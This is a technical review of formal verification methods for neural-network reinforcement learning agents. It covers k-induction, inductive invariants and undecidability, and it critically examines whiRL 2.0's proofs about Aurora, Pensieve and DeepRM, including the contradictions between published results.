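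For example, suppose that an agent's output is 3u + v, where u is its latest measurement and v the one before. Both lie between 0 and 1, and in this environment they always add up to 1. The real output is then 2u + 1, which is at most 3. If the user frees v, the output can reach 4. The simplified query still proves that the output stays below 5. If the property is "output below 3.5", the simplified query returns u = v = 1, which is spurious, and the tool has to solve the original query.

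A simplified proof can also help an engineer understand the agent. If a property of Aurora holds regardless of what the five oldest records contain, only the five newest matter for that property. These agents have few inputs with plain meanings, so a user can try the sensible combinations of them.

Freeing inputs does not always save time, because the network keeps the same number of neurons and wider input ranges can leave more of them undecided. For instance, Dethise and colleagues' queries on Pensieve could become much slower once all the download times were free.

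### A safe system on which induction always fails

A small change to the one-dimensional example makes k-induction useless. Let the network now compute

a(x) = −2·ReLU(x) − 0.1·ReLU(−1 − x)

The new term is zero whenever x is at least −1, so every run is the same as before. Below −1, however, the state drifts downwards, and its distance from −1 grows by 10 per cent at each step. A state just below −1 can stay good for as long as we like and still end up bad. The table gives the first state of a sequence of k good states that ends at −5 and then moves to −5.4:

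| k | First state |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5 |
| 2 | −4.64 |
| 10 | −2.70 |
| 100 | −1.0003 |

No run ever enters this region, but the step query does not require its paths to start in an initial state, so it returns SAT for every k. Bounded search returns UNSAT for every k, so alternating between the two never terminates.

For systems with finitely many states, Sheeran and colleagues solved this problem by considering only sequences that never repeat a state. There is a longest such sequence, so some k must settle the question. The extra conditions take a lot of computation, because every pair of states in the sequence has to differ. They would not help in the drifting system, because its state gets lower at every step and never repeats.

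de Moura and colleagues give an even simpler case of the same failure. A whole-number counter starts at 0 and rises by 2 at each step, so it never equals 3. Induction fails for every k because of sequences such as −3, −1, 1, 3, which no run can enter. The proof becomes easy with one more fact, that the counter is always even.

### Inductive invariants

The set of even numbers is an inductive invariant for that counter. Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016), in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, define the term by three conditions:

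- the set contains every initial state;
- no step leads from inside the set to outside it;
- the set contains no bad state.

Every run then starts inside the set and can never leave it, so it never meets a bad state.

For the drifting system, the interval from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant. It contains all the starting states and no state below −5. Positive numbers in the interval change sign and stay within it, and the others stay the same. A network verifier can check that no step leaves the interval, using one copy of the network. P requires x to lie in the interval, and Q requires x + a(x) to lie outside it. The answer is UNSAT, which proves safety for runs of any length.

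The same approach works for larger controllers. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work between a logical proof and a network verifier. The proof shows that any controller whose actions meet a certain condition will keep the system inside an inductive invariant. The verifier then checks that the network's actions meet this condition everywhere in the invariant. The resulting guarantee holds for any number of steps, even though each query covers only one decision.

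Padon and colleagues explain that a system is safe exactly when it has an inductive invariant, because the set of all a safe system's reachable states meets the three conditions. That set may be very hard to describe, so the practical problem is to find a simpler set that also meets them.

k-induction can sometimes avoid this problem. In the original version of the example, without the drift, the set of good states is not an inductive invariant, because 6 leads to −6. The interval from −5 to 5 is one, but two-step induction proved the property without anyone having to find it. Brain and colleagues describe k-induction as a trade-off in which a more complex check makes a simpler invariant sufficient.

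When induction alone fails, a tool can combine it with an invariant. *Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants* states that k-induction works for software only with such help. This is too strong as a general rule, since Brain and colleagues obtained 49 proofs with plain k-induction. Their combined method, which also generated invariants automatically, produced 52.

de Moura and colleagues generate the extra facts from failed proofs. If the step query returns a spurious counterexample, their method assumes that runs cannot reach its first state, excludes all states that lead to a bad state in the same way, and tries again. This succeeds on many systems, but it would not finish on the drifting one. With k = 1, the first round excludes everything below about −4.64 and the next everything below about −4.31. The limit approaches −1 but never reaches it. Working forwards from the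 initial states is much faster here, because two rounds give exactly the interval from −1 to 1.

### Why no method can always find an invariant

Amir and colleagues note that finding a useful invariant is undecidable in general, which means no program can give the right answer for every system. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that this is true even for agents with simple neural networks.

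Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. They built a ReLU network that carries out one instruction each time it runs. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its outputs are their new values. The environment only passes the outputs back as the next inputs.

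If reaching the "stop" line counts as bad, the system is safe exactly when the machine never stops. A program that could always decide safety could decide whether any such machine stops, which is impossible. Because a system is safe exactly when an inductive invariant exists, no program can always decide whether one exists.

The network in the proof has six hidden layers, but the result also holds for one hidden layer if the network has more inputs and outputs. Liveness is no easier to verify. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that it is undecidable whether a linear system controlled by a ReLU network always comes to rest.

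The counters in Schilling and Zimmermann's proof can grow without limit, whereas Aurora's inputs are bounded. Bounding the inputs does not by itself make the problem decidable, because an exact fraction between 0 and 1 can store any amount of information in its digits. On a real computer the problem is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to check, as with bounded search.

A tool can instead look only for invariants of a particular form. Padon and colleagues point out that this is a different problem, which may be decidable even when safety is not. For example, a program can always decide whether some interval is a suitable invariant for a system built from linear arithmetic. In the drifting system, such an interval [l, u] must contain the starting states, so u is at least 1. The state u leads to −u, so l is at most −u. If l were below −1, the state l would drift out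 of the interval. The only solution is l = −1 and u = 1.

Intervals are often too simple, however. Padon and colleagues give a program in which x starts at 1 and y at 2, and each step adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The property that x stays positive is true, and "x and y are both positive" is an inductive invariant that proves it. No invariant that mentions only x can work, because if y may take any value, x can jump from 1 to any number in one step.

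The problem becomes undecidable again for richer forms of invariant. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) proved this for unions of polyhedra, which are sets described by linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", but found that the problem is decidable for simple linear loops. The question for single convex polyhedra, which need only "and", remained open until September 2026, when *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proved it undecidable too, even for deterministic programs with six numerical variables.

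Monniaux notes that it is still possible to check whether a proposed polyhedron is an invariant. A program could therefore test the candidates one by one. It would eventually find an invariant if one existed, but would otherwise run forever. Practical tools rely on rules of thumb or on restricted forms of invariant, so they may miss one that exists.

### The threshold search in whiRL 2.0

whiRL 2.0 includes a feature that Amir and colleagues call semi-automated invariant inference. It is useful when a desired property is false and the user wants to know how close the agent comes to satisfying it. In their talk, Amir and colleagues describe the aim as finding the "2nd best" behaviour.

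For example, Aurora should slow down at once when all ten sending ratios are at least 2 and delays are low, but it does not always do so. To find how high the ratios must be before it always does, the user chooses an upper limit P, and the tool searches for a case in which every ratio lies between a lower limit L and P and Aurora fails to slow down. Raising L only removes possible inputs, so once the answer is UNSAT, it remains UNSAT for every higher L. The tool can therefore find the threshold by binary search.

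Suppose, for illustration, that P is 65 and that Aurora always slows down once every ratio is at least 19.5. The search would go as follows:

| L | Answer | Remaining range for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | UNSAT | 1 to 33 |
| 17 | SAT | 17 to 33 |
| 25 | UNSAT | 17 to 25 |
| 21 | UNSAT | 17 to 21 |
| 19 | SAT | 19 to 21 |
| 20 | UNSAT | 19 to 20 |

The tool returns 20, the lowest value for which it has a proof. The procedure that Amir and colleagues published never tests L = P, so if every query returned SAT, it would return P without a proof. A user who gets P should check it with one more query.

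The tool can also fix the input ranges and search for a bound on the output. For example, Aurora should not lower its sending rate on an uncongested link, but it sometimes does, so the tool searches for the lowest output Aurora can produce there, to a precision the user chooses.

Amir and colleagues publish these two results about Aurora as "Invariant A" (the limit on the output) and "Invariant B" (the threshold for the sending ratios). Neither is an inductive invariant, although their paper defines the term in essentially the same way as Padon and colleagues. The set of histories in which every ratio is at least 20 is not closed under steps, because packet losses may stop and the next record may have a ratio of 1. Likewise, a clear line can become congested. Aurora could not have a useful inductive invariant, because every state is initial and the only set that contains all the initial states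 is therefore S itself.

Brain and colleagues also use binary search to find numerical limits for their invariants. Unlike whiRL 2.0's search, their tool then tests whether any step leads outside those limits. If one does, the tool widens the limits and tests again.

Its two results are instead bounds on single decisions, which Marzari and colleagues would class as step-wise guarantees. They hold whenever the stated conditions arise, however long the agent has been running, but they do not limit the combined effect of a series of decisions. Suppose the search proved that Aurora's output on a clear line is never below −1. Each decision could then lower the rate by at most 2.4 per cent, but a hundred decisions at that limit would cut it to about a twelfth of its starting value.

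## What whiRL 2.0 proved in 2021

Amir and colleagues ran whiRL 2.0 on Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM, using a desktop computer with six processor cores. Besides the limits on Aurora's single decisions, which took seconds to find, they reported four main proofs:

| Agent | Property reported as proved | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If the line stays clear, Aurora eventually raises its rate | 2 | A few seconds |
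| Aurora | If heavy packet loss with low delays persists, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | On a slow connection with little video in the buffer, Pensieve does not choose the highest bitrate | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | If the queue is full of identical jobs, DeepRM ranks scheduling job 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is | Single decision | A few seconds |

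Only the two Aurora proofs follow an agent through more than one decision, and other published results contradict both of them.

### What the Aurora proofs would guarantee

When the induction query for liveness returns UNSAT, the desired event must occur within k states. The proof at k = 2 would therefore mean that, on a clear line, Aurora raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions. Under persistent heavy loss, it would lower its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions.

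The second result, a proof at k = 5, also implies that the induction query at k = 4 returned SAT, because whiRL 2.0 starts at k = 1 and increases k only when it has neither a refutation nor a proof. Every Aurora state is an initial state, so the model must contain a run in which Aurora loses at least half its packets and still keeps or raises its rate four times in a row.

Both guarantees depend on a narrow description of the network. Amir and colleagues state that they used Eliyahu and colleagues' formulation of the properties, in which a line is clear only if all ten sending ratios are exactly 1. A single lost packet in the history therefore makes the state count as good, whatever Aurora does. On a wireless link that loses at least one packet in every ten measurement intervals, the first property would always hold, regardless of Aurora's behavior. Similarly, the heavy-loss property holds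 regardless of Aurora's behavior if any of the ten ratios is below 2.

Aurora can also satisfy "eventually raises its rate" while its rate falls over time. If its output alternates between 0.1 and −1 on a clear line, it repeatedly raises its rate by 0.25 per cent and then lowers it by about 2.4 per cent. This satisfies the property with the deadline of two decisions, yet after 100 decisions the rate has fallen to about a third of its starting value.

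The heavy-loss proof took hours, whereas the first whiRL needed only minutes on a single processor thread to search for loops at k = 5. Much of the extra time is probably due to the larger number of unknown inputs. A loop of five states repeats the same five records of three numbers each, so it has 15 unknowns. The induction query starts with ten free records and adds another for each of the four later states, so it has 42.

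### Two papers with opposite answers

The two whiRL papers appeared within months of each other in 2021. Their results for Aurora's liveness properties were:

| Property | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On a clear line, Aurora eventually changes its rate | No violation found for k up to 10 | Not reported in the paper |
| On a clear line, Aurora eventually raises its rate | Violated at k = 2 | Proved at k = 2 |
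| Under persistent heavy loss, Aurora eventually lowers its rate | No violation found for k up to 8 | Proved at k = 5 |

The middle row contains a contradiction. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop in which Aurora never raises its rate on a clear line. Any two consecutive states in that loop (the same state twice, if the loop has only one) satisfy the induction query for k = 2, because neither is good and the system can step from the first to the second. Repeating the loop gives a sequence that satisfies the query for any larger k. With the same network, transition relation and definition of a good state, every induction query would therefore return SAT, and no proof by this method could succeed.

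The result for "eventually changes its rate" doesn't help decide between them, because an Aurora that always raises its rate in the end and one that keeps lowering it would both satisfy that property.

The two analyses must have differed in at least one respect, or one of the results is wrong. The published definitions of a good state appear to agree. Eliyahu and colleagues require a positive output whenever the line is clear, as does the appendix to the extended version of the paper by Amir and colleagues. Both teams also describe the steps between states in much the same way, with the history moving along by one record and the newest record reflecting Aurora's latest decision.

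It is less clear whether the teams checked the same network. Eliyahu and colleagues list Aurora's size as 48 neurons, which could mean either the single hidden layer of 48 that Amir and colleagues describe or the two layers of 32 and 16 in the published Aurora. Neither team states whether whiRL 2.0 ran on the network from the earlier experiments.

The conference version of the whiRL 2.0 paper does not mention the contradiction. In it, Amir and colleagues write that the first whiRL could not verify either of the two liveness properties they went on to prove. But the first whiRL had left only two liveness properties open, "eventually changes" and "eventually lowers", and had already reported "eventually raises" as false.

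The slides of Amir and colleagues' October 2021 talk list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, but they do not explain the contradiction either. The description of the archived code and experiments, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), does not address it, and the reason remains unknown.

The refutation has more support, since the later tool Reinfier also found "eventually raises" false. Anyone with both networks could check this with little computation by running the network that whiRL 2.0 verified on the states of the reported loop. If its output is never positive on those states, and each state follows from the one before, the proof is wrong.

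The heavy-loss proof has a different problem, the encoding mistake that Reinfier's developers reported. The result of the 4.5-hour computation may be correct for a query that did not express the intended property. Since Reinfier's refutation is also in some doubt, the property is best regarded as open.

### Equal rewards, different behaviour

Amir and colleagues also searched for limits on Aurora's single decisions, and what they found does not depend on either liveness proof. They trained several Aurora agents on the same data until each earned an average reward similar to the original's. They then used whiRL 2.0 to find when each agent failed to slow down immediately under packet loss with low delays.

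The agents failed in different ways. For some, only the proportion between the highest and lowest sending ratios in the history mattered, and the highest was at least twice the lowest in every counterexample. Such an agent slows down if all its recent ratios lie between 3 and 5, but may not if they range from 2 to 5, even though at least half the packets are being lost in both cases. This resembles the counterexample from the first whiRL, in which Aurora kept its rate steady under high and fluctuating losses.

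For other agents, the absolute size of the ratios mattered. Amir and colleagues give the example of an agent that always slows down when every ratio lies between 1 and some limit M, but not always when the ratios can go slightly above M. This is backwards for a congestion controller, because heavier losses can stop it from slowing down. Taken literally, the example also means that the agent always slows down when there is no packet loss, because the range includes a ratio of 1. The property "eventually raises its rate" would then be false for this agent.

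Average reward could not reveal these differences, because the histories in which the agents disagree rarely or never occurred in training. An engineer who retrains a verified agent on the same data, to the same score, therefore has to run the queries again, because the old proofs may not apply. Amir and colleagues do not report how many agents they trained or how many behaved in each way. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, returns to the question of how networks behave outside their training conditions.

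### DeepRM never prefers to wait

The first whiRL had found cases in which the cluster was full and DeepRM still tried to schedule a job, but a few cases couldn't show whether the fault was rare or systematic. Amir and colleagues settled this with over-approximation. They let all the inputs that describe resource use take any value and compared only two outputs, for scheduling the second job in the queue and for waiting. The verifier found no input for which waiting scored at least as high as scheduling that job.

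DeepRM therefore never ranks waiting first when the queue is full of identical jobs. Choosing a job is right when the cluster is idle but wrong whenever it is full, so the earlier counterexamples were typical. Amir and colleagues also proved directly that, on a full cluster with five identical jobs in the queue, DeepRM always scores some job above waiting. They describe the agent as biased towards job 2, but the comparison with waiting does not by itself show that DeepRM picks job 2, because another job could score higher.

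The proof showed that the agent never waits when the cluster is full, which no number of counterexamples could have established. Adding a few failing cases to the training data is a reasonable response to a rare error, but this agent probably needs a different reward or a rule that overrides its decisions.

The fault may do little harm in DeepRM's own simulator. If DeepRM picks a job that doesn't fit, time advances one step, just as it does when DeepRM waits. The two choices have the same effect on a full cluster, so training would have given the agent no reason to distinguish them. A real scheduler might handle an impossible request differently, such as by returning an error and querying the agent again, and an agent that always gave the same answer could get stuck.

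The proof for "identical jobs" is also narrower than that phrase suggests. The appendix by Amir and colleagues defines two cases, five small jobs and five large ones, so the proof does not cover five medium-sized jobs or the mixed queues that a working cluster would usually have.

### Which download histories the Pensieve proof covers

The first whiRL had found no run in which Pensieve kept choosing bitrates above the lowest throughout a very slow download, but it had checked only videos of up to 36 seconds. Amir and colleagues report that whiRL 2.0 proved no such run exists when each four-second segment takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

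The appendix to the extended version shows that the queries were much narrower. In each one, Amir and colleagues set the inputs as follows:

- all eight past download times have the same value, which ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 from one query to the next;
- the last bitrate and the amount of video in the buffer are fixed;
- the number of segments left in the video is free.

The queries then ask whether Pensieve can choose the highest of its six bitrates. The answer was always UNSAT.

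Leaving the number of remaining segments free improves on the earlier search because the result no longer depends on the length of the video. With k = 1, each query covers a single decision, and the result applies whenever a run reaches one of the described states.

The proof covers only 111 patterns of download times. In each pattern, all eight times are identical, with a value from 4.0 to 15.0 seconds in steps of 0.1. If each time could take any of those values independently, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ patterns. The proof does not cover a connection on which downloads alternate between 5 and 6 seconds, or one on which every download takes 5.05 seconds. Because segments differ in size and connections fluctuate, a real player would almost never record eight identical times, so few runs will ever reach a case the proof covers.

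The proof also doesn't cover the start of any video. In Eliyahu and colleagues' model, history entries are zero until the player has downloaded enough segments to fill them. The proof requires a history of eight equal download times of at least 4 seconds, which can first appear after the eighth segment, so it doesn't cover the player's first seven choices, for segments two to eight.

The property's conclusion is also weak. Pensieve satisfies the property if it chooses the second-highest bitrate, even when each four-second segment takes 15 seconds to arrive and playback stalls for most of that time. In the earlier search, every bitrate above the lowest counted as too high in these conditions. The two results therefore concern different properties, and neither implies the other.

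The 111 answers are still evidence about Pensieve. A network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so a download time of 5.05 seconds will usually lead to the same choice as 5.0 and 5.1. This is the kind of assurance that testing gives, and a proof would also have to cover the gaps between the values. That is difficult because Marabou cannot relate download speeds to download times when both are unknown.

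Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that the first whiRL and similar tools can check only "point properties", in which the user fixes the agent's situation and the action to compare against. They object that each check covers a tiny part of the input space and that an expert has to decide which points to check. This criticism fits the Pensieve proof well, but it is too broad for whiRL as a whole, since the heavy-loss queries on Aurora allow any sending ratio of 2 or more and the DeepRM proof covers every level of resource use.

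Their alternative is to compare two decisions by the same agent. If π(x) is the action that the agent takes on input x, and s is a small change to that input, the property has the form

for all x in X and all allowed s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here X is a region of inputs, f measures how the action changes, and d is the largest change the user will accept. For example, to check that the agent never reacts in the wrong direction, the user lets s raise one input slightly and sets f to the rise in the action. The verifier needs two copies of the network. Zangooei and colleagues split each property into smaller queries that compare particular outputs of the two copies.

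A property of this kind could close many of the gaps in the Pensieve proof. Suppose a verifier showed that raising any one past download time, with the other inputs unchanged, never makes Pensieve choose a higher bitrate. The single query with eight downloads of 4 seconds would then also cover every history with the same other inputs in which each download took at least 4 seconds, including histories with unequal download times and times that fall between the steps of 0.1.

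## Was it true that earlier tools could not prove?

Amir and colleagues presented whiRL 2.0 as the answer to a gap: earlier tools refuted properties and did not prove them. They described the gap in several ways in 2021, some much stronger than others:

- On the slides of their October talk, they wrote of bounded search that "we can't prove that any properties hold".
- In the paper's introduction, they wrote that whiRL could not prove properties of practical significance without very strong assumptions, and that other tools for deep reinforcement learning could not prove most relevant properties either.
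- In the section on related work, they limited the comparison to agents in communication networks, and wrote that to their knowledge no other tool could verify, as opposed to refute, a range of safety and liveness properties.
- In the conclusion, they wrote that earlier tools "mostly refute".

The slide is wrong, because Verily and whiRL had each proved a property of DeepRM. The conclusion is right as a description of the published results. The two versions in between depend on an argument with three premises:

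1. The earlier tools give guarantees only for runs of up to k states.
2. Real systems run for too many steps for such a guarantee to settle a property.
3. No other tool fills the gap.

### Guarantees for at most k states

The first premise was already familiar. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues called Verily's search incomplete and planned to add invariant inference so that guarantees would no longer depend on a small k. Two years later, whiRL 2.0 began to fill this gap.

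They also wrote that Verily could establish that an agent meets its requirements. Eliyahu and colleagues described whiRL as capable of guaranteeing natural requirements, and Dethise and colleagues listed "sound and complete proofs" among their contributions. (The last group added a small qualification. CPLEX calculates to a precision of 10⁻⁸, so they called such solvers "essentially" sound and complete.)

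All three groups were right about single decisions, because a proof that covers every allowed input holds at every step of a run. The first two groups claimed too much about longer behaviour, since neither Verily's result on Custard nor whiRL's failure to refute liveness properties of Aurora ruled out longer loops.

One could object that single-decision proofs are too narrow to establish properties of practical significance. One reason they are narrow, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, is that nobody knows the best action for most of the states an agent can meet, whereas a labelled data set in supervised learning records the right answer for many inputs. Experts therefore have to pick out situations in which the right action is obvious, such as an idle cluster with one job waiting, and the proofs cover little else.

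However, this reply would also count against whiRL 2.0. Two of its four main proofs concern single decisions, and the first whiRL could have sent the queries for all four:

- **DeepRM.** The proof takes one copy of the network, with the inputs for resource use left free.
- **Pensieve.** The proof consists of 111 queries about one decision each. Kazak and colleagues had sent Verily 160 queries of the same kind for each of their Pensieve properties.
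- **Aurora.** Both proofs use the bounded liveness query with l = 1, which whiRL already offered.

Eliyahu and colleagues used the bounded liveness query only for Pensieve. If they had also used it for Aurora, instead of searching for loops, an UNSAT answer would have been a proof.

whiRL 2.0 did add something for systems whose runs start only in certain states, because there the induction step is a different query from the bounded one. None of its four main results needed this. It also added methods for narrowing the search, and these may have mattered for the proof about heavy packet loss. That proof took 4.5 hours on a machine with six cores, or up to 27 hours of processor time. Eliyahu and colleagues ran whiRL on a single thread and stopped each query after 24 hours, so the older tool might not have finished.

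The first premise is therefore true of the guarantees the earlier teams reported for behaviour over several decisions, but not of what their software could express.

### Runs that end and runs that return

Amir and colleagues supported the second premise by noting that real systems often run forever or for many steps. But some systems, such as Pensieve, have runs that end, and for these a large enough k gives a complete proof.

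Reaching that k takes too much computation. whiRL's queries on slow connections took a few seconds at k = 2 and about an hour at k = 8. If "a few" means five, the time roughly tripled with each extra decision. At that rate, a one-minute video, with 15 segments and k = 14, would take about a month. A two-hour film has 1,800 segments, so its query would contain 1,799 copies of a 384-neuron network, or about 690,000 neurons. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, the verifiers of the time could handle tens of thousands at most. The premise therefore holds for Pensieve in practice, even though its runs are finite.

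Bounded search can also prove a property of endless runs if the system keeps returning to a region where the argument can start again. Suppose every run that starts in a set X stays safe for the next t steps and re-enters X within those steps. The same guarantee applies again from each return, so every run that starts in X stays safe forever.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used this idea in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced a method called VIPER. They wanted to prove that an agent never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which it moves a paddle to keep a ball from leaving the bottom of the screen. They assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball, so within a fixed number of steps, a ball that starts in the upper part of the screen must either return there or get past the paddle. A solver showed that it always returns. The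 agent in this proof was a decision tree, but the argument would be the same for a network small enough to copy t times.

A bounded guarantee is least useful when an agent runs for longer than it did in training. Designers usually train agents in episodes of limited length, but an operator may then leave the agent running indefinitely. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, give this as one reason to want a proof that covers unlimited time, which shows whether the agent's good behaviour extends beyond its training episodes.

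### The tools that the 2021 paper compared itself with

Amir and colleagues cited whiRL, Verily and Metis as examples when they wrote that existing approaches had focused on refuting, but Metis is not a verifier. Elsewhere, they mentioned Dethise and colleagues' work as a way of finding attacks on agents, although it also contains proofs.

Their related work section lists some methods that do prove safety over many steps, including one for a robot with a neural controller and two that supervise an agent while it runs. It omits VIPER and a second method for neural controllers. Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues had cited both methods in earlier papers but set them aside with little discussion. They described extracting a decision tree as an approach for agents without deep networks, and wrote that research on neural controllers concentrated on the continuous nature of physical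 systems.

The training method is a poor reason to exclude research on neural controllers from the comparison, because a verifier analyzes only the trained network, whose weights are fixed. Zangooei and colleagues make this point about their own tool, which they can apply to an agent trained with any algorithm.

### Following a physical system through time

Most earlier proofs about neural controllers used reachability analysis. The user supplies equations for the physical system, such as a car or a drone, and a set of starting states. The tool calculates a set that is sure to contain every state the system can reach, and checks that this set contains no bad state.

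In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) wrote that they were the first to verify a closed loop with a neural controller. Network verifiers like whiRL's handle piecewise-linear functions, but most physical systems follow nonlinear equations. One could train a ReLU network to imitate the physical system and verify it together with the controller, but Ivanov and colleagues object that it is unclear what this would show about the real system.

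They turned the problem round and rewrote the network as a physical system. Their networks use the sigmoid activation function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. For a neuron that receives the sum x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

g(0) = ½
dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g)
g(1) = σ(x)

A quantity that starts at ½ and follows this equation for one unit of time therefore ends at the neuron's output. For x = 2, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. All the neurons of a layer can evolve together, and then the system switches to the equations for the next layer. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. Existing tools for physical systems can then analyse the controller and the car as one system.

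Ivanov and colleagues used this method to prove that a network trained by reinforcement learning drives an underpowered car up a hill within the limits of the task. They also proved that a drone reaches its goal without hitting an obstacle, though its network had learned by imitating another controller rather than by reinforcement learning. Their method's running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, while a mixed-integer method's grew exponentially, although the mixed-integer method was faster on small or shallow networks.

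Kazak and colleagues had believed that Verily was the first of its kind, but the hill-climbing proof appeared nine months before it.

Two further methods followed in 2019:

- Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that steers among obstacles by laser measurements and moves according to linear equations. They divided its surroundings into a finite number of cells and used a solver to find out which cells the network could drive it to from each of the others. They could then work out from which cells the robot never hits an obstacle.
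- Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, replaced the network with a polynomial over a small region of inputs at a time. They calculated a strict bound on the difference between the two and carried it through the system's differential equations. Their examples had between 2 and 17 state variables.

Tools of this kind usually cover a limited time. Each step adds a little over-approximation, and Marzari and colleagues note of a similar 2021 method that the sets become looser as the time horizon grows. Another approach, MOSAIC, covers a limited number of steps by design. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Bacci and Parker (2020) designed MOSAIC to give probabilistic safety guarantees.

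### Sets that no run can leave

Calculating the reachable states one step at a time may never give a proof. Suppose the state is a number. At each step, the network halves it and the environment then adds a disturbance between −1 and 1. If runs start between 0 and 1, the reachable states lie between −1 and 1.5 after one step, between −1.5 and 1.75 after two, and between −1.75 and 1.875 after three. The limits approach −2 and 2 but never reach them, so the calculation never ends.

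A slightly larger interval, from −2.5 to 2.5, is enough for a proof. It contains all the starting states, and from any state in it the next state lies between −2.25 and 2.25, so no run ever leaves the interval. This makes it an inductive invariant, which proves that x stays below 3 in runs of any length.

Bacci and colleagues search for such sets automatically, for ReLU networks that control systems with known equations. Separate limits on each variable are often too loose, so their method uses template polyhedra, which also limit combinations such as position plus speed. The tool uses mixed-integer programming and interval arithmetic to calculate how large each chosen combination can get. The result is a set that contains every reachable state, that no run can leave, and that excludes the bad states. The method accepts linear, piecewise-linear and many nonlinear equations, and they tested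 it on a range of standard control problems.

Bacci and colleagues call this the first method for verifying the safety of neural controllers over unlimited time, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* repeats the description. The robot study by Sun and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it was first. Because that study uses finitely many cells, a search for unsafe cells can continue until it finds no more, and the remaining cells are then safe over unlimited time.

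For the third premise, the dates matter more than who came first. Amir and colleagues put an early version of their paper online in May 2021. Bacci and colleagues presented theirs at a conference in August, the same week as the conference on whiRL. In October, Amir and colleagues described their work as "a (first?) method for proving properties" of systems driven by reinforcement learning, but by then it was not the first.

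### Proofs about a replacement or a supervisor

Other researchers avoided the difficulty of verifying a network by proving properties of a simpler model. VIPER turns a trained network into a decision tree, weighting its examples with the same formula Metis later used. Besides the tree that never loses at simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues obtained one that provably keeps a pole balanced on a cart. These are full proofs, but they apply to the trees, not the original networks.

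Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, kept the network and put a verified program beside it. Their tool searches for two things together: a short program that imitates the network, and an inductive invariant that the program never leaves. When the agent runs, the system handles each decision as follows:

1. The network proposes an action.
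2. The supervisor uses the equations of the environment to predict the next state.
3. If that state lies inside the invariant, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the program chooses the action instead.

The combined system stays inside the invariant forever if the equations are right. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or replaced by random choices.

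Researchers usually call this kind of supervisor a shield. Amir and colleagues cite two such works, *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Lorber and colleagues, 2020) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018). The second also checks whether the environment's observed behaviour matches the verified model. While it does, the agent may choose only actions that the proof allows. When it doesn't, the proof no longer applies, and the agent tries to return to conditions that the model covers. Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simple model of a car that keeps its distance from the one in front.

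Marzari and colleagues write that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states. Eliyahu and colleagues discuss a looser kind of supervisor, which Schapira helped develop. It switches to a safe policy when it detects signs that an agent's decisions have become unreliable. They point out that it reacts after trouble has begun, whereas verification can rule out a scenario in advance.

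A supervisor can enforce some properties without equations. For example, a rule could raise Aurora's rate slightly if five decisions in a row on a clear line have failed to raise it. The property "Aurora eventually raises its rate on a clear line" is then true by construction, so nobody has to verify the network. A similar rule would enforce the property about heavy packet loss. Such a rule doesn't show how often the network would have violated the property without it, and frequent overrides could hurt performance.

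### What is left of the claim

Amir and colleagues could defend the third premise by replying that each of these methods proves something different from what they wanted. The table compares them with whiRL 2.0's work on Aurora:

| Work | Subject of the proof | Required model of the environment | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | The network | Equations | Limited |
| Sun and colleagues | The network | Linear equations and a map | Any |
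| Dutta and colleagues | The network | Equations | Limited |
| VIPER, simplified Pong | A decision tree | Equations | Any |
| Zhu and colleagues | The network with a supervisor | Equations | Any |
| Bacci and colleagues | The network | Equations | Any |
| whiRL 2.0, Aurora | The network | How the record of past observations shifts | Any |

The methods of Sun and colleagues and of Bacci and colleagues come closest, because they concern the network itself and have no time limit. They differ from whiRL 2.0 in their model of the environment. Engineers know how a car or a robot responds to its controls, but nobody has equations for other senders' Internet traffic. For the same reason, Verisig could not be applied to Aurora, even though it accepts the hyperbolic tangent activations of the original network, which Eliyahu and colleagues had to replace.

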